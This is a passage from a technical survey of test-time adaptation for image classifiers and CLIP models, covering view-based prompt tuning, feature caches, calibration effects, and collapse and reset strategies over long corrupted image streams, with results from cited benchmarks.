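Still, alignment seems to matter for entropy methods as well. Zhou and colleagues found positive average alignment on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, where Tent improved accuracy on all 15 corruptions. When consecutive images in a stream were strongly correlated, alignment became negative and Tent collapsed. As in the 2019 experiments, measuring alignment requires labels, so it is more useful for explaining success or failure than for predicting it.

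### Training on labelled neighbours

A different explanation applies to large pretrained models, which may have seen data similar to most test images. In *Specialization after Generalization*, Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025) argue that even these models are too small to represent everything they have learned equally well. Test-time training can temporarily devote their capacity to what matters for one image.

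They tested this with image features from a CLIP model and no distribution shift. For each ImageNet test image, they found the 50 training images with the most similar features and trained the final linear layer on those images and their labels. Accuracy rose from 78.3% to 79.4%. The method requires keeping the labelled training set, or at least its features, which makes it much more demanding than any in the table above. The result also provides little evidence about whether label-free training helps under shift.

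The accompanying theory assumes that an image contains only $s$ of $d_1$ possible concepts, which the network has to squeeze into a much smaller number of features, $d_2$. One linear layer can't separate all the concepts at once. In an example that the researchers constructed, its average squared error is $1-d_2/d_1$, or 0.875 with 512 features and 4,096 concepts. A layer trained on $k$ neighbours has to deal with only a few concepts, and its squared error is at most of order

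$$\frac{\sigma^2 s\log(d_1/s)}{k},$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures noise in the labels. This bound assumes that neighbours in feature space share concepts, that a few concepts suffice to label them, and that training finds such a sparse solution. An experiment on simplified CLIP features supports the second assumption. Neighbourhoods contained about 180 concepts, but a classifier restricted to about 40 of them was just as accurate.

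The improvement is a clear case of compensation. Hübotter and colleagues applied ten of the specialised layers to the whole test set, and the layers averaged 77.0%, below the original layer's 78.3%. The benefit also shrank as they enlarged the classifier on top of CLIP's features, as expected if the original problem was a lack of capacity.

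## Views, prompts and caches in vision-language models

A model can also specialise to one test image without labelled neighbours by comparing its predictions for several *views* of the image, which are cropped, flipped or otherwise altered copies. Much of this research uses CLIP, where a method can change the class descriptions without changing either of its two networks. Other methods for CLIP store the features of earlier test images and use them to help classify later ones.

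### Learning from views of one image

Suppose a CLIP model has to classify a photograph of a gull on a dark cliff as "raven" or "gull". It gives "gull" a probability of 45%, so it gets the image wrong. The probability of "gull" is 95%, 90%, 55% and 40% for four crops of the photograph.

Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021), in *MEMO*, use such views to adapt any trained classifier. Their method averages the predictions $p_i$ for all $N$ views and takes one gradient step to reduce the entropy of that average:

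$$\bar p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N p_i, \qquad L=H(\bar p).$$

The average in the example is 70% gull, so the step pushes the model's prediction towards "gull". The step can change every weight in the network. The updated model then classifies the original photograph, and the model returns to its original weights before the next image.

MEMO minimises the entropy of the average because the average of the entropies would ignore disagreement. If one crop is 99% gull and another is 99% raven, each prediction has an entropy of only 0.06, but their average has the two-class maximum of 0.69. In general,

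$$H(\bar p)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N H(p_i)+\mathrm{JS}(p_1,\dots,p_N),$$

where the Jensen–Shannon divergence JS measures how much the views disagree. Lowering the sum doesn't guarantee more agreement, however. Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026), in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, constructed a case with three views and four classes in which a step reduced the loss while disagreement rose.

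Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) filters the views before averaging their predictions. In *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, Shu, Nie and colleagues (2022) reason that a crop that misses the object will often produce an uncertain prediction. TPT usually makes 64 views, keeps the 10% with the lowest entropy and takes one gradient step on their average prediction. In the example, keeping the two most confident crops would raise the average to 92.5% gull. The step changes only the prompt, a few vectors that initially stand for "a photo of a". TPT restores the initial prompt before the next image.

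ZERO (2024) uses the same views and filter but takes no gradient step. It counts each remaining view's most probable class as one vote, so the two confident crops give "gull" two votes.

### Consulting earlier images

TDA, short for training-free dynamic adapter, also leaves CLIP's weights and prompt unchanged. It keeps a positive cache of features from confident predictions, filed under their pseudo-labels, and a negative cache of features from uncertain ones. *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives its prediction rule, which for a single class $c$ amounts to

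$$s_c=s_c^{\text{text}}+\sum_{j\in P_c}A(z\cdot q_j)-\sum_{j\in N_c}A'(z\cdot q_j).$$

Here $s_c^{\text{text}}$ is CLIP's ordinary score, $z$ is the new image's feature vector and each $q_j$ is a stored feature vector. The set $P_c$ contains confident images labelled $c$, and $N_c$ contains uncertain images for which $c$ was one of the plausible answers. The functions $A$ and $A'$ give more weight to similar images, typically through $A(u)=\alpha e^{-\beta(1-u)}$.

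With $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=5$, a stored gull with a similarity of 0.9 adds 1.21 to the score for "gull", and a stored raven with a similarity of 0.7 adds 0.45 to that for "raven". CLIP's original score for "raven" was 0.20 higher than for "gull", so "gull" now leads by 0.57 and its probability rises from 45% to 64%.

| Method | What changes for the current image | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
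| MEMO | All the network's weights | Nothing |
| TPT | The prompt | Nothing |
| ZERO | How the views' predictions are combined | Nothing |
| TDA | The class scores | A few feature vectors per class |

Any gain from MEMO, TPT or ZERO is therefore compensation. TDA can produce learned adjustment, because features stored from one image can improve the prediction for another. The clearest case is EuroSAT, a set of satellite images of ten kinds of land. In the benchmark that accompanies *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, TDA scored 54.1% on EuroSAT, while frozen CLIP and TPT both scored 42.0% and ZERO scored 37.2%. TDA can use earlier images for information about how other forests and rivers look from above, which crops of a single image don't contain.

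How well a cache works depends on the quality of its entries. On ImageNet-A, TDA scored 49.5% when the images easiest for CLIP came first and 48.1% when the hardest came first, perhaps because early confident images make better entries. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) points to the same dependence on reliable samples, and its method stores accumulated class prototypes instead of individual images.

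### How well entropy selects views

Sukumar and Thayasiyam measured what each stage of the view-based methods contributes by changing one stage at a time on ImageNet-A while reusing the same views and image features. Selecting views contributed 18.94 percentage points, and the way of combining them contributed 2.13. The gradient step changed the result by −0.03 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from making no update.

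Entropy is thus a useful filter on average. The researchers then asked whether it could fix the remaining errors. They call an error *reducible* if the averaged prediction is wrong but at least one view predicts the correct class. Between 49% and 73% of errors were reducible, so a better choice of views could in principle correct them.

Sukumar and Thayasiyam measured the probability that a randomly chosen correct view has lower entropy than a randomly chosen incorrect view of the same image, where 0.5 is chance. With a vision transformer, this probability was 0.788 over all images but only 0.503 on reducible errors. With a ResNet-50, it was 0.738 and 0.501. Images with reducible errors might give low values only because their confident views happened to be wrong together. To control for this, they split each image's 64 views at random, used one half to identify reducible errors and measured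 the probability on the other half.

The split rules out accidents of sampling, but not a cause in the image itself. If a dark cliff leads the model to confidently label crops as ravens, it will do so in both halves. Part of the result is therefore nearly circular, since the images that entropy selection gets wrong will tend to be those where confidence is misleading. The result still matters in practice because it suggests that drawing more crops and filtering them the same way won't correct these errors.

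On the reducible errors, accuracy was 17.2% when views were chosen at random, 20.2% when they were chosen by entropy, and 84.0% when they were chosen using the correct label. Entropy therefore achieved about 4.5% of the possible improvement over random choice. The 84.0% upper limit is generous, however, because one of dozens of views may produce the correct label by chance.

Entropy also ignores which class a view favors, so a view that is 90% gull has the same entropy as one that is 90% raven. To measure how much this matters, Sukumar and Thayasiyam trained two regressors to identify good views from the same class probabilities. One received them in class order and the other received them sorted by size, which removes the class names. Keeping the class order improved accuracy by 8.6 points on average and helped in all 40 combinations of dataset and model. The regressors were trained on labels,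 so this shows only that the information exists. Nobody has yet found a good way to extract it without labels.

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Context Learning for Evidence-Balanced Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, offer an explanation for why confident views make the same mistake. In their example, many crops of a green sleeping bag on grass show a long green shape outdoors, which also suggests a tank. If seven views are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 71% of the time, but voting gains nothing if all seven rely on the same misleading cue. The paper's method finds image regions that support two candidate classes equally and adjusts the prompt so that those regions favour neither.

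### Ranking by crop area

The program that makes a crop already knows how much of the image the crop covers. A crop of 8% of the photograph might show only rock and still get a confident prediction. Sukumar and Thayasiyam therefore combined each view's entropy rank with its rank by area,

$$(1-\omega)\,r_i^{\text{entropy}}+\omega\,r_i^{\text{area}},$$

and kept the views with the best totals. This improved accuracy on 14 of 15 datasets, and the average rose from 63.2% to 64.2%. The exception was a texture dataset, where accuracy fell by 0.8 points. A different entropy formula with no information about area reached 63.6%, and adding area to that formula brought little further gain.

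The comparison somewhat favours the new rule, because the researchers used labelled images from the same dataset to choose $\omega$ and the number of views to keep, while the entropy baseline kept its published settings. How well crop area ranked the views on reducible errors also predicted which datasets would benefit (a rank correlation of 0.95). The researchers call this measurement label-free, but it depends on knowing which views are correct. They wrote down two explanations in advance for why area helps, and both failed, so the cause is unknown.

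### When the gradient step matters

The TPT results in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (the TTABC benchmark) are hard to reconcile with the −0.03-point effect of a gradient step. On ImageNet-A, frozen CLIP scored 47.9% and TPT scored 52.0% with one step. Twenty steps raised TPT's score to 56.1% but took about 15 times as long as one step (23,943 seconds versus 1,546).

TTABC concludes that the views matter more than the optimisation. This is somewhat too strong for TPT, which gained 3.8 points of accuracy from using more views, 3.0 from filtering them and 4.1 from extra optimisation steps. The conclusion fits TPS better, which adjusts each class's text vector directly. TPS gained 7.5 points from more views and 7.7 from filtering, but only 0.7 from extra steps.

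The two studies probably differ because they take the prediction from different inputs. Sukumar and Thayasiyam measured the average prediction over the selected views, before and after a gradient step. The standard implementation of TPT uses the selected views to tune the prompt and then classifies the original image, so the views can affect its prediction only through the gradient step.

With two classes, the step pushes view $j$'s score for "gull" relative to "raven" in the direction of

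$$p_j(1-p_j)\,\log\frac{\bar p_{\text{gull}}}{\bar p_{\text{raven}}},$$

where $p_j$ is the view's probability of "gull". The logarithm is positive whenever the average already favours "gull", so the step normally strengthens the average's existing answer. That makes little difference to a method that uses the average. But the original photograph was only 45% gull, and a prompt that favours "gull" a little more could correct it.

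The factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ also means that confident views contribute least to the gradient. The crop rated 95% gull contributes about a fifth as much as the one rated 55% gull. TPT's filter keeps the confident views, which may be one reason a single step transfers so little of what the views contain.

TTABC's other results fit this explanation. ZERO takes its answer directly from the views and scored 56.1% on ImageNet-A with no gradient steps, the same as TPT after twenty. Without filtering, TPT fell only to 49.1%, whereas in the audit filtering raised the averaged prediction's accuracy by almost 19 points. Poor crops do more damage when their predictions are averaged into the answer than when they are only used to adjust a prompt. A direct test would check whether TPT's extra steps correct the same images that ZERO gets right.

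MEMO's results show a similar contrast. Sukumar and Thayasiyam tried 54 settings of its gradient step, and none improved the averaged prediction. Zhang and colleagues classified the original image after the step and beat simple averaging by 1% to 10% on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. The two studies also used different models, so this comparison is only suggestive. For CLIP, if the system has already computed the views, combining their predictions is fairly clearly the practical choice, because it uses far fewer computing resources than tuning a prompt on them. In TTABC, peak memory use was 3.8 GiB for TPT and 1.8 GiB for ZERO.

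TPT also needs to reset its prompt after each image. When TTABC kept the tuned prompt from one ImageNet-A image to the next, accuracy was 50.6% over the first 500 images, 17.4% over the third 500 and about 3% by the end. When TTABC used the true labels to select only correct views, accuracy stayed between 59% and 67%. The labels also helped with the current image, so those figures don't measure learning from earlier images, but they show that the collapse came from incorrect views and not from keeping the prompt. Replacing a fifth of the correct views with incorrect ones did little harm, while replacing half caused a collapse within 1,000 images.

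### Natural shifts and corruptions

The table gives accuracies from TTABC for a CLIP vision transformer. The natural shifts are ImageNet-V2, -A, -R and -Sketch, and the corruptions are the 15 in ImageNet-C at severity 5.

| Method | What it uses or changes | Natural shifts | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen baseline | Nothing | 57.20 | 25.51 |
| TPS | Class text vectors, tuned on views | 63.01 | 27.43 |
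| DoTA | Stored feature statistics for each class | 62.53 | 25.81 |
| ZERO | Votes from views | 60.93 | 22.95 |
| TPT | Prompt, tuned on views | 59.91 | 25.55 |
| R-TPT | Prompt, with weighting of views to resist attacks | 59.63 | 4.54 |
| TDA | Cached features | 58.50 | 27.86 |
| DeYO | Normalisation layers | 57.86 | 34.98 |
| BCA | Stored estimates of class features and frequencies | 57.56 | 3.93 |

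The frozen model scores 66.72% on the same ImageNet photographs without corruption, so we can meaningfully measure how much of the accuracy lost to corruption each method recovers. DeYO recovers 23% of the loss and TPT about 0.1%, while ZERO increases the loss by 6%. But DeYO was among the weakest methods on natural shifts.

TPT's average combines losses of about four points on each of the three kinds of noise with gains of between 0.3 and 2.3 points on each of the other 12 corruptions. ZERO's accuracy fell from 13.3% to 3.8% on Gaussian noise but rose from 17.1% to 23.5% on low-contrast images. Every crop of a noisy photograph contains the noise, so the model may make the same errors on all the views, and selecting the views with the most confident predictions could make the result worse. Changing the normalisation layers, by contrast, can correct the features themselves.

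BCA's 3.93% is far below the frozen baseline, and its 0.12% on Gaussian noise is close to chance for 1,000 classes. BCA updates its class estimates from its own predictions, so early mistakes may have led to later ones, although TTABC doesn't isolate the cause. R-TPT's score calls for more caution because its evaluation included adversarially perturbed inputs, which may account for some of the loss.

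Even on natural shifts, the gains from using multiple views are weak evidence of adaptation to the shift. ZERO improved on frozen CLIP by 2.2 points on ordinary ImageNet and by an average of 2.2 points on ImageNet-V2, -R and -Sketch. TPT improved on it by 2.1 and 2.2 points, respectively. Using several crops seems to make CLIP slightly better at classifying photographs and drawings in general. Only on ImageNet-A were the gains larger, at 8.2 points for ZERO and 4.3 for TPT.

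*Ramen* (2026) combines a cache with the normalisation updates that work on corruptions. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ramen*, store each past image's features together with the gradient of its entropy. For a new image $i$, the method finds the most similar stored images in every predicted class and adds up their gradients, giving image $j$ a weight of

$$e^{-H(p_j)}\,e^{-\beta\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert}.$$

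Ramen updates the normalisation layers with this sum, classifies the image and restores the original weights. The reset keeps the stored gradients valid because they were all computed at those weights. Reusing them also cut the time for a test on 150,000 images from over 115 hours to 14 minutes.

Bao and colleagues tested a larger CLIP model on ImageNet-C with all 15 corruptions mixed together. The frozen model scored 41.6% using seven prompt templates. TDA, which only caches features, raised this only slightly, to 42.7%, while Tent reached 46.7% and Ramen 49.2%. In a similar test on CIFAR-100-C, 40.9% of the images that Ramen retrieved had the same corruption as the test image, compared with 6.7% for random retrieval. On DomainNet's six visual styles, Ramen beat the frozen model by only 1.5 points.

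### Gains over TPT and transfer to SigLIP

*The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduced TTA-VLM, a benchmark for comparing methods under the same conditions. It covers 15 datasets: ImageNet, its four natural-shift sets and ten specialised collections of subjects such as flowers, aircraft and satellite images. Most tests use CLIP with a ResNet-50. Some use SigLIP, which also has an image network and a text network but trains them with a different loss. The table gives percentages, and lower is better for calibration error.

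| Method | CLIP, natural shifts | CLIP, specialised | CLIP calibration error, specialised | SigLIP, natural shifts | SigLIP, specialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen baseline | 40.7 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 67.3 | 73.9 |
| TPT | 43.8 | 57.8 | 11.3 | 68.2 | 74.1 |
| ZERO | 44.2 | 55.8 | – | 72.4 | 71.4 |
| TPS | 43.8 | 56.9 | 21.2 | 72.2 | 73.7 |
| TDA | 42.2 | 58.1 | 9.2 | – | – |
| BoostAdapter (TDA with views) | 44.9 | 58.6 | 17.3 | – | – |
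| ECALP (graph of stored features) | 42.5 | 59.4 | 32.2 | – | – |

With CLIP, later methods improved on TPT by at most 1.0 point on natural shifts and 1.6 points on the specialised datasets. Some larger leads in other studies may come from better text prompts. For example, TPS beat TPT by 3.1 points on natural shifts in TTABC, but it also used class descriptions written by GPT-4. When Sheng and colleagues gave both methods the same single template, the lead disappeared on this CLIP model.

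Sheng and colleagues conclude that the methods transfer poorly to SigLIP, which is true on the specialised datasets but less so under natural shifts. On the specialised datasets, TPT was the only one of seven methods to beat the frozen model, and by just 0.2 points. Under natural shifts, ZERO gained 5.1 points, more than it did on CLIP, mainly because its accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 45.1% to 61.8%.

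Methods also added little to models that were already fine-tuned. With a prompt learned from labelled ImageNet images, TPT gained 0.9 points on the specialised datasets. On a model trained to resist adversarial attacks, TPT lost 0.3 points, while ECALP gained 5.0.

### Harm to calibration

A model is well calibrated if, for example, its predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To compute the *expected calibration error*, Sheng and colleagues sorted the $n$ predictions into 20 bins by confidence and averaged the gap between accuracy and mean confidence:

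$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{20}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\big|.$$

TPT doubled this error on the specialised datasets, and ECALP made it more than five times as large. ZERO has no entry because it produces votes without confidence scores. Overconfidence is unsurprising in methods that minimise entropy, but TDA and ECALP do not minimise it. Adding scores from stored images can also widen the gap between class scores by more than the evidence justifies.

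Some methods limit the damage. C-TPT, a version of TPT that also controls the spread of the class text vectors, had an error of 6.6% on the specialised datasets while keeping most of TPT's accuracy gain. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a correction after adaptation. If the adapted prediction has lower entropy than frozen CLIP's for the same image, the method divides the logits by the smallest temperature $T\geq1$ that restores the frozen entropy. In the TDA example, the prediction of "gull" would drop from 64% to 55%, matching CLIP's original confidence in "raven".

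This correction does not change the predicted class, so accuracy stays the same. It assumes that frozen CLIP's uncertainty is about right. That is a reasonable starting point on the specialised datasets but less so on ImageNet-A, where Sheng and colleagues measured a calibration error of 21.3% before adaptation.

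## Adapting over long and changing streams

When TPT kept its tuned prompt from one image to the next, its accuracy on ImageNet-A fell to about 3%. Any method that trains on its own predictions and keeps the resulting changes could fail in a similar way, and the risk grows with the length of the stream. A deployed camera might take millions of pictures while the weather, the light and the dirt on its lens keep changing. Most of the experiments described so far used one kind of shift at a time and ended after 50,000 images or fewer.

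### Error accumulation and forgetting

Carrying changes forward can help as well as harm. The raven and gull classifier that moves its threshold to minimise entropy collapsed when haze suddenly added 2.5 to every brightness. If the haze instead adds 1.5 at first, the threshold moves to 3.5. When the haze later thickens to add 2.5 in total, the threshold is already above the ravens' new average of 2.5, so it moves up to 4.5, where accuracy is 97.7%.

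When the haze lifts, gulls average 4, so a threshold of 4.5 misclassifies most of them and accuracy drops to 65%. This is *forgetting*, because the threshold that suited the haze no longer suits the original images. As the classifier keeps adapting, the threshold moves further above the gulls until every bird is classified as a raven and accuracy falls to 50%. This further loss is *error accumulation*, because each step trains on wrong predictions and makes the next ones more confidently wrong. If the haze returns, the threshold may by then be so far above all the birds that the entropy gradient is close to zero and accuracy stays at 50%, even though the classifier used to handle haze well.

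Maharana and colleagues point out that a model adapting at test time forgets the general ability it had before deployment, whereas in ordinary continual learning a model gets worse at earlier labelled tasks. Marsden, Döbler and Yang (2023), in *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction*, measured this loss of general ability by running Tent on 40,000 images with one corruption and testing the adapted model on all the other corruptions. A higher learning rate improved accuracy on similar corruptions but reduced it on different ones and on clean images. Fine-tuning with correct labels had the same effect, so forgetting doesn't require wrong pseudo-labels.

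Error accumulation shows up when a model adapts to several corruptions in sequence. Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, ran Tent through the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-100-C without resetting it. Its error was 37.2% on the first corruption and 90.4% on the last, where the frozen model's error was 41.2%.

In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) reproduced this rise and fall in a model with two features, one normalisation layer and one linear layer. Their corruption added noise mostly at right angles to the direction that separates the two classes. With moderate noise, entropy minimisation reached high accuracy and stayed there. With stronger noise, accuracy rose and then fell, because scaling up the noisy feature made predictions more confident. The model's weights also grew without limit. The same growth appeared in a ResNet-50, but only after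 accuracy had collapsed, so weight size is not a useful early warning.

### Staying near the source weights

CoTTA, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, keeps two copies of the network. The *student*, with weights $\theta$, takes a gradient step on each batch to match the predictions of the *teacher*, with weights $\theta'$. The teacher then moves slightly towards the student:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \beta\theta' + (1-\beta)\theta,$$

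usually with $\beta=0.999$. An average of many past students tends to make fewer mistakes than the latest one. If the source model has low confidence in an image, CoTTA also averages the teacher's predictions over altered copies of it. Finally, it restores a random selection of the student's weights to their source values $\theta_0$:

$$\theta_j \leftarrow M_j\,\theta_{0,j} + (1-M_j)\,\theta_j, \qquad M_j\sim\operatorname{Bernoulli}(p).$$

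With $p=0.01$, this restores about 1% of the weights after each batch. Over a sequence of CIFAR-10-C corruptions, Tent's error was 20.7%. The averaged teacher reduced it to 18.3%, the altered copies to 17.4% and random restoration to 16.2%.

EATA, whose sample filters appeared earlier, also adds a penalty to its loss that anchors the weights to their source values:

$$\lambda\sum_i \omega_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2, \qquad \omega_i=\frac1Q\sum_{q=1}^Q\left(\frac{\partial \ell(x_q,\hat y_q)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2.$$

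The importance $\omega_i$ is an estimate of *Fisher information*. It is large if a small change to weight $i$ would greatly affect the loss on source-like images $x_q$, so the penalty discourages changes to such weights more strongly. Niu and colleagues designed the penalty to prevent forgetting. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, a 2024 follow-up, explains that EATA computes the importances once, before adaptation, using pseudo-labels $\hat y_q$. EATA therefore doesn't need true labels for this step, but it still needs the images. Press and colleagues note that its published code takes 2,000 clean ones from ImageNet's validation set.

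ROID, the method that Marsden and colleagues introduce, blends in a little of the source model after every step:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\alpha\,\theta_t+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0.$$

This makes the effect of each update fade over time. With $\alpha=0.99$, for example, an update loses half its effect after 69 steps. If every step pushed a weight the same distance $u$ in the same direction, the weight would never move more than $99u$ from its source value, whereas without blending it would move $1{,}000u$ in 1,000 steps. The model could still collapse, because it might become inaccurate within that distance. ROID also includes sample weights and a correction for class frequencies.

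The bluntest safeguard is a *full reset*, which sets $\theta\leftarrow\theta_0$ every $T$ steps and erases helpful and harmful changes alike.

### Why an averaged teacher only delays collapse

Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, divide each of the student's updates into the step that correct labels would have produced, $d_n$, and an error $\epsilon_n$ that comes from wrong pseudo-labels:

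$$\theta_n=\theta_{n-1}+d_n+\epsilon_n.$$

Writing out the teacher's average then gives

$$\theta'_n=\beta^n\theta_0+(1-\beta)\sum_{i=1}^n\beta^{n-i}\theta_i.$$

With $\beta=0.999$, the source weights make up 37% of the teacher after 1,000 batches and less than 1% after 5,000. The rest comes from past students, including their errors. A worse teacher supplies worse pseudo-labels, which add larger errors to the next student. Experiments suggest that the errors grow over time, although the formula doesn't guarantee this because they could partly cancel out.

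Sójka and colleagues tested two training losses with an averaged teacher and with a teacher whose weights never change. They ran the usual sequence of 15 ImageNet-C corruptions either once or 20 times.

| Student | One pass | 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency loss, averaged teacher | 27.3% | 7.9% |
| Consistency loss, fixed teacher | 28.8% | 31.3% |
| Contrastive loss, averaged teacher | 35.5% | 22.1% |
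| Contrastive loss, fixed teacher | 35.4% | 36.9% |

The fixed teacher prevented collapse in both cases. But recomputing the statistics alone scored 31.4% over 20 passes, so the student learned nothing useful beyond that correction when trained with the consistency loss. It gained 5.5 points with the contrastive loss.

A fixed teacher can also make a good method perform worse. The full version of CoTTA scored 52.8% over 20 passes with its averaged teacher and 35.4% with a fixed one. But such comparisons depend on the length of the test. An averaged teacher with $\beta=0.9999$ scored higher than the fixed teacher over 20 passes but much lower when Sójka and colleagues extended the test to 100.

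### The Continually Changing Corruptions benchmark

Press and colleagues built *Continually Changing Corruptions* (CCC) because existing tests were too short to reveal slow collapse. The usual long test joined the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions end to end. The frozen model's accuracy varied widely from one corruption to the next, so it was hard to tell whether an adapting model was deteriorating or had reached harder images.

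CCC applies two corruptions to every image, each at a severity from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25. Press and colleagues first measured a frozen ResNet-50's accuracy on 5,000 images for every pair of corruptions and severities, which took 463 million corrupted images. They then used these measurements to plan gradual transitions:

1. Start with one corruption at a severity that gives the desired accuracy.
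2. At each step, either weaken the first corruption or strengthen the second, following a path that keeps the frozen model's accuracy as close as possible to the target.
3. When the first corruption is gone, begin a transition from the second to a third.

The three difficulties have target accuracies of 34%, 17% and 2%. The three speeds use 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images per step. With three orders of corruptions, there are nine runs per difficulty and 27 in all. Each run has 7.5 million images, or about 117,000 batches of 64. The images all come from ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, so each photograph appears about 150 times per run on average, with varying crops and corruptions.

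The table gives average accuracy for a ResNet-50. "Joined ImageNet-C" is the older test, which is a tenth as long.

| Method | Joined ImageNet-C | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen baseline | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Recomputed statistics | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| EATA without its anchor | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
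| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

RDumb uses EATA's filtered entropy loss without the anchor and fully resets the model every 1,000 steps. On the older, shorter test, EATA did better without its anchor. On CCC at medium difficulty, removing the anchor reduced EATA's accuracy from 35.4% to 1.1%. A developer relying on the older test would therefore have discarded the part that prevented collapse.

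CoTTA collapsed in these tests even though it restored 0.1% of its weights at each step, and so restored a typical weight about once every 1,000 steps, as often as RDumb does. RDumb restores all the weights together, whereas most of CoTTA's student is always in its adapted state and the teacher still averages over it. This difference may not fully explain the collapse, because the methods also use different losses.

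EATA was the only earlier gradient-based method to stay above the frozen baseline at all three difficulties. With a vision transformer, however, it scored 38.5% at medium difficulty, below both the frozen model (42.0%) and RDumb (50.2%). Doubling the strength of the anchor penalty lowered the transformer's score to 16.5%, perhaps because a very strong penalty makes the gradient steps overshoot.

Sójka and colleagues also tried fixed teachers on CCC. In four methods, including CoTTA, replacing the averaged teacher with a fixed one raised accuracy from 1.1–13.1% to 16.3–26.3%. Recomputing statistics without any training still did better than all four, at 27.3%.

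### What the success of resets implies

RDumb retains nothing for more than 1,000 batches, yet it outperformed every method that could retain information for longer. The longer-term information must have helped those methods less than the errors that came with it harmed them.

Keeping updates for a shorter time still helped. At medium difficulty, RDumb gained 21.6 points over the frozen baseline. Recomputed statistics account for 10.6 of these points, which are compensation. The other 11.0 depend on gradient steps kept from earlier batches. These points are learned adjustment because RDumb predicts each batch before training on it, but the next reset erases that adjustment.

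Press and colleagues also varied the reset interval, using four corruptions outside the main benchmark. Accuracy was 42.1% with resets every 125 steps, 46.0% every 500, 46.7% every 1,000 and 46.4% every 2,000. EATA without its anchor typically reached its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 200 steps, or 12,500 images, and then declined more slowly than it had risen. It therefore seems to learn most of what it usefully can about a corruption within a few hundred batches, and can relearn it quickly after a reset. These methods did not accumulate enough longer-lasting knowledge to outweigh their errors, but the results don't show that doing so is impossible.

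### Resetting when predictions drift

RDumb resets at a fixed interval, regardless of when the images change. At medium difficulty, a transition in CCC has about 34 steps, which take around 530 batches at the fastest speed and 2,650 at the slowest. RDumb may therefore reset after the images have already changed, or while its adjustments are still useful.

Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, resets the model when its predictions suddenly look unusual. One version tracks the running mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of the prediction entropy $H_t$, and resets when

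$$\frac{|H_t-\mu_t|}{\sigma_t}>k.$$

Another version applies the same rule to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current prediction and a reference distribution. Each version can use a full reset or a *soft reset*, $\theta\leftarrow\lambda\theta_0+(1-\lambda)\theta$. The soft reset has the same form as ROID's blending but happens only when the method detects drift.

| CCC medium | Fast | Middle | Slow | Average |
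|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDumb | 37.4 | 42.7 | 44.7 | 41.6 |
| Entropy trigger, full reset | 43.1 | 44.3 | 45.2 | 44.2 |
| Divergence trigger, full reset | 42.7 | 43.5 | 45.0 | 43.8 |
| Entropy trigger, soft reset | 40.2 | 40.6 | 44.3 | 41.7 |
| Divergence trigger, soft reset | 43.4 | 37.8 | 43.8 | 41.7 |

The best version gained 5.7 points over RDumb at the fastest speed and 0.5 at the slowest. This makes sense if the benefit comes from timing, since a 1,000-batch interval covers almost two transitions at the fastest speed. Each run used one million images instead of 7.5 million, which makes this a weaker test of long-term stability. Mishra chose $k=2.5$ from results on CCC itself, although values of 2 and 3 also gave higher averages than RDumb.

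These gains don't show that the model carries knowledge from one shift to the next. The two best versions erase all adaptation at each reset. Soft resets, which keep part of the adapted model, barely improved on RDumb's average. A separate ablation reports 44.3% for a soft reset, which is hard to reconcile with the table. Mishra acknowledges that the method has no long-term memory to help when a corruption returns.

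### Resetting the last layers first

Full resets can reduce accuracy for many batches even when they prevent collapse. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) compared RDumb's accuracy in the ten batches before and after each reset on CCC's hardest level. About 40% of resets reduced accuracy, by an average of 11.6 points, and the model took 214 batches on average to recover. The other resets raised accuracy by an average of 4.3 points.

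Their method, *adaptive and selective reset* (ASR), watches how concentrated the predictions are. It averages the logits over a batch, converts the average to probabilities $\hat p_t$ and computes

$$C_t=\sum_c\hat p_{t,c}\log\hat p_{t,c}.$$

This is negative entropy. For 1,000 classes it is −6.9 if the probabilities are equal and close to 0 if one class dominates. ASR resets part of the model whenever $C_t$ exceeds its own running average $\bar C_{t-1}$. The share of layers to reset, counting back from the output, is

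$$r_t=r_0+\lambda_r\,(C_t-\bar C_{t-1}),$$

up to a maximum of 100%. For a ResNet-50, $r_0=0.5$ and $\lambda_r=20$, so an excess of 0.01 resets the last 70% of layers. ASR starts from the output because earlier research found that damage from wrong labels begins there.

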